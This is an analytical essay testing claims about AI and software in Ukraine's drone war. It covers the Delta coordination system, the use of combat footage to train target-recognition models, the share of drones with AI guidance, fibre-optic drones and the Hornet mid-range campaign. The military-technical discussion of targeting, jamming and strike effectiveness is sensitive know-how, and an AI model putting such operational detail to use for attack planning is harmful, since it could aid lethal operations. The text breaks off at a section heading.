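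In its key findings, CSIS says that "AI replaces 99 percent of human labor" in sound and text analysis. The figure, as the study later shows, is an estimate by Teplukhin, Griselda's seller, of the labour Griselda saves in processing intercepts. The summary doesn't mention that the figure comes from the seller or that it covers only one product.

The 99% estimate isn't absurd, but it makes sense only if people never look at the great majority of calls, presumably because the software has found nothing of interest in them. If a person needs five minutes to process a call by hand, a 99% saving leaves an average of three seconds of human attention per call, which is too little to check a transcript. Most military phone traffic probably is dull, and without the software much of it might go unheard anyway. If calls are filtered this way, the important error is Griselda discarding a useful one,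 and CSIS gives no rate for that. It does give a 1.6% false-positive rate for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles and reports them to Delta, typically within 12 seconds.

### The case that coordination matters more than the drone

Bondar and Mande argue that the software that coordinates drones is now the fighting system itself rather than a supporting tool. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine fields about 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so someone has to track whose drone is where and which target it is after. They write that "whoever has the better glue", meaning this software, "wins more engagements, faster." They also want the United States to widen its definition of autonomous weapons to include such software.

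Arithmetic supports their case for a common system. If each of *n* types of drone had to exchange data directly with every other type, developers would have to build *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, which is 10 for five types and 79,800 for 400. If every type connects to Delta instead, 400 connections are enough. No army would need all 79,800, since most types have no need to exchange data with each other, but a fleet this mixed could hardly work together without a hub.

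Kostiuk and colleagues similarly conclude that across the whole army, artillery included, the main drivers of operational tempo (the pace at which an army can act) and combat effectiveness are software integration and information management rather than the performance of the weapons. They cite Armor's shorter coordination times and Kropyva, a program that calculates artillery fire. Kropyva's updates can correct for the different propellant charges that donor countries supply, which makes fire with mixed foreign ammunition more accurate. Rob Lee, an American military expert, told Current Time that the drones themselves are not the key to the drone war, because someone has to collect, process and pass on what they see. Even Russian military theorists name Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, according to Bondar and Mande, and Moscow is urgently building an equivalent.

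This is a better argument for Kiro's thesis than anything in his column, but it is only partly convincing. Ukraine's drones would achieve much less without Delta, but they would also achieve much less without batteries or explosives, and Delta would achieve very little without the drones. Showing that the software matters more would require comparing similar brigades with similar numbers of drones before and after they adopted it. Its uneven adoption in 2022 would have been ideal for this, but neither study makes the comparison.

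The number of hits reported by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine has risen sharply, but too much else changed at the same time to tell how much the software contributed. Delta supported attacks on more than 2,000 targets a day in August 2025. By June 2026 the ministry was reporting more than 6,600 confirmed drone strikes a day, and the monthly total had almost doubled since January, from 105,798 to 200,218. More drones could explain part of the increase, and so could better recording, because the army was introducing Mission Control in the same months. *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* by Livingstone (2026) explains that Mission Control feeds directly into the points scheme, which gives units a strong reason to log every hit. The 2026 total also includes shelters and enemy drones shot down, which the August 2025 figure may not.

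Mission Control could eventually provide much better evidence. By October 2026 it had logged more than 3 million drone and artillery strike missions since March, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Mission Control за пів року зафіксував понад 3 млн місій ураження*. Because the system records missions as well as results, the ministry should be able to compare how often each type of drone succeeds per launch, a comparison missing from the claims about last-mile guidance.

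Delta mostly shows people what is happening, with AI helping to spot things. Danylo Tsvok, whose AI centre the defence ministry founded in March 2026, wants a single operating system that also recommends decisions, from the frontline unit up to strategic command, along a front of 1,200 kilometres. He forecasts a "war of operating systems" and told Reuters that the advantage will go to the system that has more data, understands it better and proposes solutions. Ukraine has made a start with Marichka, an in-house AI that is meant to cut battle planning to minutes. *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) presents it as a rival to Palantir, which still supplies that layer.

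Tsvok is describing a system his centre hopes to build, and his guess of three to five years puts the war of algorithms between 2029 and 2031. If the system consistently gave better advice than a competent staff, the case for software would be much stronger than it is today.

### Weapons, links and people

Faster information produces more hits only if an army has enough weapons to use it. Suppose Delta doubles the number of targets that a brigade learns about in time, from 20 to 40 a day. If the brigade can launch 50 drones a day and one in five hits, it scores 10 hits with either list, though the longer list lets it choose more valuable targets. Now suppose last-mile guidance raises the success rate to 80%. The 50 drones could then hit all 40 targets on the longer list, but only 20 with the shorter one. Delta's value therefore depends on how many drones the army has and how often they hit,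 and an army that is short of drones should probably buy those first.

Some of Ukraine's shortages have little to do with information. Delta can show a brigade where a glide bomb has landed, but it cannot replace the weapons needed to stop the next one. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, listed several shortages, Current Time reported in July 2026. He said Ukraine has no effective answer to Russia's guided glide bombs, too few jammers against the video links of Russian drones, too few tactical radars for its interceptor drones to work well, and no ballistic missile of its own.

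The system also needs an internet connection, and Ukraine depends heavily on Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite service. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine had about 5,000 terminals in early 2022 and as many as 200,000 in October 2025. SpaceX decides where the terminals work and how much bandwidth they get, so a commercial or political decision in the United States could cut off much of the video that feeds Vezha. The European alternative, OneWeb, has bulkier equipment and too little capacity for the army's drone video, and its operator expected to send only 5,000 to 10,000 terminals.

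Ukrainian units have adapted by combining satellites with mobile networks and radio relays, and by using software that tolerates a bad connection. Kropyva can work offline, which helps to explain why it remains, with Delta, among the army's three most-used combat systems, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. A map marker also needs far less data than live video, so a crew might still receive a target's position when the link is too poor for Avengers to detect the target. These measures reduce the dependence on satellites, but much of the software still relies on satellites and terminals that Ukraine doesn't control, which complicates the thesis that software is replacing hardware as its advantage.

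Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a single FPV strike: a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to decide. They see software as the only way to reduce that number, and they may be right, but a better map does not by itself make the crew smaller. Wide access to Delta also increases the risk of leaks. Lee points out that the US Army restricts this sort of information to fewer people for that reason, whereas Ukraine lets even junior commanders use Delta, with some limits. He considers the risk worth taking in Ukraine's circumstances.

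Mass production and coordinating software also support each other more directly. Delta is indispensable because there are 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of flights to coordinate, whereas an army with a few dozen identical drones could manage with radios and a paper map. The drones also supply much of Delta's information. If Tsvok is right that the side with more data will have the advantage, an army that fell behind in drones would soon have a worse map as well.

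## What is the combat footage worth for training AI?

Kiro's third claim is that Ukrainian organisations hold millions of hours of combat video from thousands of drone operators, and that this is a unique dataset for training military AI. The archive exists and is probably about as large as Kiro says. But recognition models learn mainly from frames that people have selected and labelled, and the labelled collection that Ukraine's defence ministry has announced would run for less than two days as continuous video.

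### Where "millions of hours" comes from

The phrase most likely goes back to OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that brings together drone crews' video feeds. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said in December 2024 that it had collected 2 million hours of footage since 2022 and served more than 15,000 crews (Hunder, 2024, *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*). The team built OCHI to show commanders all the nearby drone feeds on one screen, and began storing the video after realising it was a useful record of the war.

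Dmitriev's numbers are consistent with each other. Two million hours in about 1,000 days is about 2,000 hours a day. He said OCHI was adding five or six terabytes a day, or 2.5 to 3 gigabytes per hour of video, which is normal for compressed high-definition footage. At that pace, the archive would have reached about 3 million hours by the time Kiro's column appeared.

OCHI does not seem to have published a newer total. In August 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* repeated "millions of hours" without a new count. Officials count video streams or frames instead of hours. In 2025, a deputy defence minister said fixed-wing drones were producing more than 50,000 video streams a month, 112.ua reported. The ministry's training data platform, Avengers Labs, named after the recognition software, holds 5 million annotated frames, mostly from Delta.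 OCHI is a separate system, so Kiro's "millions of hours" probably describes an archive of raw video rather than a dataset ready for training.

### From raw video to a dataset

Suppose a company wants its drone to recognise Russian howitzers from high altitude on winter nights. Much reconnaissance video shows empty fields, so the developers first have to find the flights where a howitzer appears. They take a few frames from each and throw away near-duplicates.

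People then draw and label the boxes. CSIS reports that the ministry lacked the staff for this, so volunteers and private companies helped, and the Avengers team wrote common rules on matters such as resolution, season and metadata. Without them, one volunteer might label a burnt-out howitzer as a target while another ignored it, and the model would receive contradictory examples.

Labelling is expensive. At 30 seconds per frame, 5 million frames take about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for 21 people. OCHI's 2 million hours of footage contain 216 billion frames at 30 frames a second, and labelling them all would take 900,000 people a year. Software can speed this up a lot by proposing boxes for people to correct, but somebody still has to check the difficult cases. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that the American agency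 that analyses satellite and aerial imagery gave Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over seven years.

Developers have to split footage into training and test sets by flight rather than by frame. Consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and nearly identical, so if one is used for training and the next for testing, the model can score well by memorization. The Avengers team's test images include the same type of tank in different colours.

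Once soldiers are using the model, they find cases it gets wrong, which the developers label and use to retrain it. Retraining doesn't always take much data. When a new type of drone appears, the team behind the Zvook microphone network needs about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain its software.

### How many different examples?

A drone that circles over one tank for ten minutes records 18,000 frames, all of the same tank in the same field and the same light. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent examples *m* similar ones are worth:

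*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how alike the frames are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.5, the 18,000 frames are worth two independent ones, and circling for an hour would still yield only two. The formula strictly applies to estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to training. A new angle on the same tank can be quite useful for training, but footage of a different tank is worth far more than another minute of the same one.

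The same reasoning applies to the whole archive. Suppose 5% of OCHI's 2 million hours show a military vehicle, an average sighting lasts five minutes, and crews film each vehicle 20 times. The 216 billion frames would then contain 1.2 million sightings of 60,000 vehicles. All three assumptions are guesses, and 60,000 vehicles would still be a superb collection, but it is much smaller than "millions of hours" suggests.

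Played at 30 frames a second, the ministry's 5 million frames would last about 46 hours, though the labellers surely drew them from far more video. The number of flights is a better measure of their variety. *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (Hunder, 2026) reports that Fedorov put it at "tens of thousands" in March 2026. If that means 50,000, each flight supplied about 100 frames on average. Ukraine has far more video than it has labelled. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, so the labelled data may come from roughly as many flights as Delta now shows in a single day.

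### Who may train on the data

Ukraine offers labelled data on two platforms. The government launched the first, Brave1 Dataroom, on 20 January 2026, according to Hubina's (2026) *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*. It started with air defence and holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The platform runs on Palantir's software and is open to Ukrainian developers who pass a security check, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Developers use it to train and test models for interceptors, which are drones that bring down other drones.

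Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June. The ministry says that real data "significantly improves" recognition accuracy, and that one Brave1 participant has technology that can automate 95% of an interception. It gives no figure for the improvement, and does not say how it calculated the 95% or whether the participant used the Dataroom. The 95% figure is encouraging for Ukraine's air defence but is almost no evidence of the data's value.

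Avengers Labs also covers ground targets such as tanks, artillery and infantry, and it is the platform that foreigners can use. In June, Reuters described the Dataroom as the project for sharing data with allies, but according to the ministry's own pages, it is open only to Ukrainian developers. In March, Fedorov invited allies to train models on Ukraine's data. The ministry opened Avengers Labs to Ukrainian companies in August, according to OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026). Companies qualify only if their owners and managers have no ties to Russia, they do no business there and they are not under sanctions.

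Britain signed an agreement on 24 August to become the first foreign partner. In return, it offered Ukraine help from its universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fail. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in April Ukraine had promised German partners battlefield data from Delta. This seems to conflict with Germany's letter of intent on Delta, which excludes combat data, unless the two are separate arrangements.

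The ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that British companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the dataset. Presumably they can keep the models they train but not the images.

The first British product from the partnership turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that protects military bases from protesters and spies. The British government says the project uses Ukrainian data, but pictures of tanks are unlikely to have contributed much. Britain was still considering uses closer to Kiro's argument in late August, when a defence source told Janes that it might use the data for target identification and decision support.

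### What real footage adds

Combat video shows vehicles hidden by crews whose lives are at risk, which footage from a training range cannot. It shows them under real netting, in smoke, mud and snow, at night, and through cameras whose picture is breaking up because of jamming. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst, told Reuters that machines have to learn what is or isn't a road, a natural obstacle or an ambush, which people recognise intuitively. Combat video also records the results of real attacks, which staged footage cannot. Dmitriev wants AI to learn from these results which tactics and weapons work best.

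Dmitriev also said, with a founder's enthusiasm, that an AI given 2 million hours of video would become "something supernatural". CSIS found developers doing well with much less, using footage from their own missions or social media. ZIR System trained its model on open-source data and says the model can detect targets, from infantry to tanks, at 1 kilometre. If public data is enough for that, the archive probably helps most with harder cases, such as detecting a camouflaged gun at night.

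A large collection helps even developers who need only a small one, because they can filter it. If a fifth of the ministry's frames are thermal, a quarter of those show winter and a tenth of those winter frames were shot from the right altitude, the developers of the howitzer drone get 25,000 suitable frames out of 5 million. A collection of 50,000 frames would give them 250.

The best way to measure the footage's value would be to train the same model with and without it, then test both versions on unseen combat video. Neither the ministry nor its partners seem to have published such a comparison.

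### What the footage leaves out

Drone crews film what interests them, so the archive mostly shows places where somebody expected to find the enemy. CSIS reports that the software in Vezha, Delta's video module, gives streams with a lot of activity priority over footage of empty fields. If the people choosing training frames do the same, the training data will contain too few of the barns and bushes that the model must learn not to mark.

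Missed targets are a worse problem. If neither the crew nor the labeller notices a tank under a net, the frame goes into the dataset as empty woodland, and the model learns to ignore tanks like that one. An army most needs software to find the best-hidden vehicles, which are also the most likely to be mislabelled. Jamming causes a similar gap because a ground station can record only the video it receives, so footage of a jammed attack often stops just before the moments developers would most like to study.

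Footage also loses value as equipment changes. The Avengers team's roadside video from 2022 lost much of its value within months. Tanks change slowly, but drone designs change every six weeks, according to CUAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*. Suppose footage loses half its value every six months while crews keep filming at a constant rate. The useful stock then levels off at about 8.7 months' worth of fresh footage, however long the war lasts. A newcomer filming at the same rate would have half that amount after six months and three-quarters after a year. Under these assumptions, an army gains more from continuing to film and label than from owning a large archive. This makes Fedorov's promise of constantly updated data, which RBC-Ukraine reported in March, more valuable to partners than the headline total.

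### Is the data unique?

Ukraine's ministry is not the only supplier of labelled footage from the war. Fedorov calls Ukraine's data "unmatched anywhere else in the world", and the ministry says private companies would find it virtually impossible to build a dataset of comparable scale and quality. But two months before the ministry opened Avengers Labs to companies, Enabled Intelligence was already offering more than 500,000 hours of labelled drone footage from the war to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. At one labelled frame per minute, that would be 30 million frames, six times the ministry's total. The company did not tell DefenseScoop where it got the video or how densely it had labelled it, so its collection may be less impressive than it sounds.

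The footage is still extremely scarce for NATO countries, which would face much of the same equipment in a war with Russia but cannot film it in combat themselves. Russia can film the same front from the other side. Its AI has to learn different targets, but both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles and operate in much the same weather, landscape and jamming.

Kostiuk and colleagues warn that systematic collection of battlefield data to train Russian and Chinese models could make NATO lose the technological competition. They don't say how much data either country has, and they seem to rely largely on an interview with one Ukrainian drone commander. Still, the warning is plausible, at least for Russia. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers have much larger and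 more varied datasets than closed military programmes, and retrain their models continuously. It also describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that appears to choose targets without an operator. The drone's use has caused civilian casualties, so it may well be poor at recognising targets, but Russia evidently had enough data to build it.

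## Is the drone war over?

Recent figures give little support to the title of Kiro's column. *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026) reported on 3 December that Russia had also passed 10,000 in a single day in October. *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August* (Vivdych, 2026) equates that total to one drone a day for every 1.5 kilometres of front. CSIS also credits drones with roughly 80% of strike missions.

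FPV drones and drone-dropped munitions accounted for about 40% of damaged vehicles in 2024 and reportedly 60–70% by early 2025, according to *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu's July 2026 report for the Hudson Institute in Washington. This is the opposite of the falling share of losses that the title also implies. The figures stop a year before Kiro's column, so they can't rule out a later fall, but one is hard to believe when Russia launches 10,000 attack drones in a day.

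A milder reading of the title is that drones are still in use, but their results now depend on AI. Testing this requires knowing how many drones use AI and how much it improves their results.

### How many drones use AI?

In 2024 Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and built nearly 2 million drones in total, which suggests that about 0.5% were AI-enhanced. This figure compares orders with production, so it is weak evidence of their share in combat. Some of the 10,000 may have arrived late, and some military units may have fitted guidance modules that the state never ordered. Breaking Defense discussed a million guided drones for 2025 as a possibility, not a count of deliveries.

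In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army had used AI drones at scale. The closest thing to a count of their combat use was for a new Russian drone that reportedly chose its own targets. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these a day, or about 900 to 1,500 a month, in test groups of two to six. Ukraine had just tested a "mothership", a larger drone that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and, according to Fedorov, can find and strike targets autonomously. It does not seem to have caught on, since *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) explained in September 2026 why drone carriers had "faded away".

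Simpler AI spread much further. CSIS wrote in June 2026 that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance were already routine in Ukraine, although nobody had fielded a drone that could reliably do everything by itself. By October, dozens of units were using The Fourth Law's guided drone. In November, six months after Kiro declared that the old war was over, Fuchs (2026) reported in *KI am Schlachtfeld* that both sides' drones increasingly fly with the help of AI. The article's headline quotes someone saying "we are at the turning point".

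None of this shows what share of the drones flown are guided, because a unit that uses guided drones may fly ten or a thousand of them a month. There seems to be no published figure for 2025 or 2026 to compare with the 0.5%. The best count of combat use is for the Hornet, an American-built drone with some AI functions. 24 Канал's *ВСУ массированно запускают милдстрайк Hornet по россиянам* (2026), published in early September, reports that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. That matches the number of AI drones in the whole 2024 order. But Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Even at 200,000 a month, Hornets would make up only 1.7% of the total, and their pilots may not need the AI on every flight.

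A precise share would still not show how much the fighting depends on AI, because some of the guided drones would have hit anyway. Suppose a share *s* of an army's drones has guidance, and guidance multiplies the success rate by *r*. The fraction of all hits that would have been misses without the software is then:

*s*(*r* − 1) / (1 + *s*(*r* − 1))

| Share of drones with guidance | Hits that depend on it, if it doubles the success rate | Hits that depend on it, if it quadruples the rate |
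|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% |

The evidence suggests that last-mile guidance could plausibly double an average pilot's hit rate in suitable conditions. At that rate, half of all hits would still happen without the software even if every drone carried it. If the manufacturers' claim of a fourfold increase were right, drones would still make every hit, but the software would account for most of them once more than a third of drones had it. Ukraine may conceivably have reached a third, but nobody has published the numbers to show it.

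### Who flies them

On most guided flights, a person also does nearly all the flying. If the target is 10 kilometres away and the software takes over for the last 500 metres, the pilot flies 95% of the distance. At 100 km/h, the software steers for 18 seconds of a six-minute flight. Those seconds are disproportionately important because jamming is often worst then, but the army still needs a pilot for the rest of the flight.

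CSIS counts three to six people behind each FPV strike. Suppose an army launches 6,000 FPV drones a day and each crew flies ten of them. That takes 600 crews, or 1,800 to 3,600 people, not counting relief for days off. If software doubled the hit rate, 300 crews could achieve the same number of hits. Software that let one pilot handle two drones would reduce staffing less, because the engineers would still have to prepare the same number of payloads.

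Ukraine's choice of targets suggests that Russia's drones depend heavily on people. By August 2025, Ukraine had begun a campaign to kill the operators of Rubikon, Russia's elite drone organisation. The campaign had greatly reduced Rubikon's effectiveness by early 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). In one 24-hour period in May 2026, Ukrainian forces attacked 117 drone launch positions. Rubikon was also struggling to train enough good recruits as it expanded. If algorithms flew the drones, killing operators would achieve much less, because Russia could copy the software instead of training replacements.

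### The fibre-optic drone

While machine vision was still unreliable, both armies scaled up fibre-optic drones, a much simpler answer to jamming. A glass cable carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video as pulses of light, so a hill between the pilot and the target doesn't block them. The drone doesn't need to transmit a radio signal, so the enemy can't find it by listening for one.

According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers worked on fibre-optic drones in parallel with machine vision, probably hoping to gain an advantage without waiting for the software to mature. Armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades. From mid-2024 the drones caused Ukraine serious problems, because they could strike armoured vehicles precisely despite jamming and were simple enough to mass-produce. A year later the Ukrainian government was racing to catch up with Russian production,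 and a Ukrainian company commander said the forces were concentrating on bringing in fibre-optic drones.

The cable has drawbacks. The drone must carry all of it from the start, so a longer range means a heavier spool and less capacity for explosives or batteries. The cable can snag on trees or break, and the pilot has to avoid routes that would tangle it. It may also leave a visible trail back towards the crew, and it doesn't ease the shortage of pilots.

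The cable's great advantage over last-mile guidance is that it works for the whole flight. In the earlier example, only 48 of 100 guided drones hit, largely because jamming stopped 40 before their pilots could lock on. Suppose cables get 90 of 100 drones to the target area and the other ten snag. To match the 48 hits, the pilots would need to hit with 53% of those 90. A good pilot with a clear picture might manage that, but a beginner probably wouldn't. An army with many skilled pilots should therefore value the cable more, while one with hurriedly trained pilots should value the software more.

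The National Guard's figure of 70% fibre-optic drones means that most drones in one large part of Ukraine's forces now rely on hardware to address the problem that Kiro expects algorithms to solve. More than 30% of the Guard's drones could still use AI, because a drone can have both a cable and guidance software.

### The Line of Drones

Kiro lists the Line of Drones, which Kasapoğlu calls Drone Line, among the signs of the new era. This Ukrainian defence ministry programme is meant to create a belt about 10 to 15 kilometres deep in front of Ukraine's positions. Drones in this belt are supposed to find and hit Russian assault groups, vehicles and supplies before they reach Ukrainian infantry. Sensors do some of the work of forward observers, FPV and bomber drones spare soldiers some direct firefights, and constant coverage from the air lets fewer soldiers watch a wider sector.

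The reason for all this is a shortage of infantry. Kasapoğlu describes Ukrainian positions about 50 metres apart, each with two or three soldiers, or 40 to 60 soldiers per kilometre. Along a 1,200-kilometre front, that is 48,000 to 72,000 soldiers in the most forward positions. Germany held the Western Front in 1915 with roughly 2,200 soldiers per kilometre. A line as thin as Ukraine's would be easy to break through if attackers could reach it in strength.

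Kasapoğlu gives no results for the programme itself, but the general picture fits its aims. The Institute for the Study of War put the zone in which drones threaten any person or vehicle at 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line in May 2026, deeper than the planned belt. Russia's average advance fell from 9.76 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025 to 2.9 in the same months of 2026, not counting areas that small groups had only infiltrated. However, every Ukrainian brigade has drones, including those outside the programme, and Russia's drones also make the zone dangerous. Measuring the programme's contribution would require comparing sectors with and without it.

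The Line of Drones is poor evidence for Kiro's title, whatever its results, because it is a plan to hold ground by keeping more drones in the air for more of the time. Software could help mainly by making each drone more useful.

### The Hornet and the campaign against supply routes

The mid-range strike campaign of 2026 is much better evidence for the thesis. Ukrainians use "middle strike" for attacks between about 35 and 300 kilometres behind the front, beyond the reach of ordinary FPV drones. Ukraine sharply expanded these attacks in the spring and summer, and Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, credits the Hornet drone with opening the Russian rear to attack. The Hornet costs about $5,000 and carries a Starlink terminal. It is made by Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat, which was founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt,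 according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

The effects were quickly visible. Footage from May showed Ukrainian drones hitting at least 35 trucks and other vehicles near highways, some more than 100 kilometres from the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. On 21 May the Russian-installed governor of Kherson restricted civilian trucks on a main road to Crimea. A few days later Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a "logistics lockdown" to expand the campaign, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian mid range frontline drone attacks limit Russian logistics* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* reports that a Ukrainian corps's drones later reached a border checkpoint in Luhansk, more than 205 kilometres from their operators.

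The claim that AI made the difference comes largely from Russian military bloggers. They overwhelmingly credited the Hornet, citing both its AI and its Starlink connection, and said Russian jamming didn't work against it. They had good reason to study the drone carefully, but an observer on the ground can't easily tell whether software or a pilot on a satellite link is steering it through jamming. Some bloggers also feared that Ukraine would fully automate the Hornet within six to twelve months, so they evidently believed it still needed a person.

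The Institute for the Study of War sees "no single reason" for Ukraine's successes that spring. Ukraine had first spent months attacking Russian air defences, which made it easier for later drones to get through. The open-source project Oryx confirmed from images that Ukraine destroyed 77 surface-to-air missile systems and 23 radar stations in 2025. Ukraine had also regained the lead in drone numbers. In April, the deputy head of the president's office, Pavlo Palisa, said Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. In February, according to a Russian blogger, Ukraine flew 300 to 400 drones at once over one small area to support a counterattack.

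The software in the institute's explanation is mainly Delta, which helped commanders plan and look for weaknesses in Russian logistics. Delta's role supports Kiro more than the Hornet does. It is also a case for a shared map and better staff work, and the institute gives equal credit to the new army corps whose staffs use that map.

The AI improves the Hornet, but the campaign depends more on the drone's range, price and Starlink satellite link. Without the link, a pilot on the ground would lose a low-flying drone long before it had gone 150 kilometres, because the curve of the Earth blocks direct radio signals. The AI guidance would then be useless, because it follows a target chosen by a person and nobody could choose one. Without the AI, the pilot could still find a truck over Starlink and fly the drone into it, though probably with more misses against moving vehicles. And if the drone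 cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, the 10,000 launches would have cost $500 million instead of $50 million, and Ukraine would surely have made fewer of them.

Ukraine's other mid-range drones support this. Farrell watched a regiment launch the Zozulia, a drone the size of a small car with a simple petrol engine and a wooden propeller. Its pilots can fly it from anywhere in Ukraine over satellite internet. A crew member praised the new drones because they carry big bombs and "don't lose signal", and didn't mention AI. Korshak (2026) likewise writes in *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia* that Ukraine has fielded newer and better aircraft for the campaign, but that "it comes down to the pilots". Nobody seems to have published a comparison of hit rates for Hornets and for satellite-linked drones without AI on the same roads, which would show what the software adds.

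On 1 February 2026 SpaceX cut off Starlink for Russian forces in Ukraine, and some Russian drone crews had to switch to more conspicuous antennas, which made them easier to find and attack. The Institute for the Study of War calls the cutoff a strong catalyst for Ukraine's counterattacks but not their main cause, since Ukraine had started them by 29 January. Russia has since extended the range at which it can control drones to 175 kilometres with its own mesh networks, in which several devices relay a signal, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Extends Drone Control Range to 175 km Using Mesh Networks* (2026).

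### How much the campaign achieved

Some doubt that the campaign has changed much. The blog Events in Ukraine cites a pro-Ukrainian analyst who thinks drones hit at most 1–5% of the vehicles on key roads. It also cites the Ukrainian publication Strana, which argues that either side would need tens or hundreds of times more mid-range strikes to make a big difference at the front. The blog mostly relays other people's estimates, so its claims warrant some caution. Strikes on depots have decreased, probably because Russia now spreads its supplies over more places.

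The significance of the 1–5% figure depends on whether it is the risk on each trip or the share of trucks hit over the whole campaign. If it is the risk on each trip, it is devastating. A truck that makes 20 trips a month with a 3% risk each time has only a 54% chance of surviving the month (0.97 to the power of 20). Even at 1%, the army would lose 18% of its trucks every month. If it is the share hit over the whole campaign, Russia can replace them. The restrictions on road traffic suggest that Russian officials took the threat seriously, but such restrictions are consistent with a wide range of loss rates.

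The advantage may not last. The Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to develop countermeasures eventually, and one Russian blogger thought this would take more than six to twelve months. In September Farrell still found that Ukraine had the upper hand, and Kryzhanivska wrote that mid-range drones remained effective on some of the most intense parts of the front. But Russia had launched about 2,800 jet-powered drones in August, eight times as many as in June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*. Ukraine had been getting closer to managing the slower propeller-driven Shaheds, and the jet-powered drones, which fly faster and higher, forced it to adapt again to a change in hardware rather than software.

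### War at machine speed?

Among the analysts, Kasapoğlu holds the view closest to Kiro's. The Hudson report's summary describes drone warfare as having changed from a contest of platforms into a battle at machine speed, "dictated by algorithms". It calls this "hyperwar", a term from a 2017 article. In a hyperwar, AI, sensors and autonomous systems shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting until a slower enemy can't respond in time.

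The report's most striking example is Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia. A Ukrainian team of about ten used Delta to combine intelligence, identify targets and coordinate attacks. In roughly half a day it notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other strikes on a force of several thousand. Fast coordination must have helped, but Kasapoğlu also notes that the NATO troops moved as if nobody could see them, which made them easy targets for any drone crew. The exercise shows what experienced Ukrainians can do to unprepared opponents, whereas Russian soldiers learned to disperse and hide years ago.

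The body of the report is much more cautious than its summary. It says a person still flies or supervises the drone in most cases, while AI interprets the picture, identifies objects or helps with the final approach. Its core lesson is that "inexpensive, updateable, and attritable mass under human command is here to stay" ("attritable" means cheap enough to lose). Its account of Ukraine's sea drones resembles the story of the Hornet. It describes the decisive element as a satellite link that let operators steer all the way to the target, which Ukraine could field much sooner than a fully autonomous boat.

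Kasapoğlu also discusses a classic way to weigh quality against numbers, the equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester developed in 1916. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of drone crews on two sides, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which each crew destroys enemy crews. Each side's losses depend on the other's strength:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the fight, so side A wins if *aA*² is larger than *bB*². The numbers are squared because a larger force both inflicts more losses and spreads the enemy's fire over more crews. If Palisa's 1.3 to 1 advantage in drones meant 1.3 times as many crews, Russia's crews would have to be 69% more effective to cancel it (1.3² = 1.69).

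Kasapoğlu rightly objects that these equations assume identical units with fixed effectiveness, whereas a drone's effectiveness depends on its pilot and software, the terrain, and jamming, so the 69% is not a forecast. When drones attack infantry or trucks rather than each other's crews, the simpler rule from earlier applies, and hit rate and numbers matter equally. But when crews hunt each other, as they increasingly do in Ukraine, numbers may matter more than software.

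## How autonomous are the weapons, and who decides to fire?

In almost every Ukrainian system in regular use, people still choose the target and usually steer the weapon most of the way there. Kiro's column seems to imply more autonomy than this when it presents Ukraine as a world centre for "autonomous combat systems". Drones that needed no crews would have the advantage that the enemy could not hunt their operators.

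### Finding, choosing, approving, hitting

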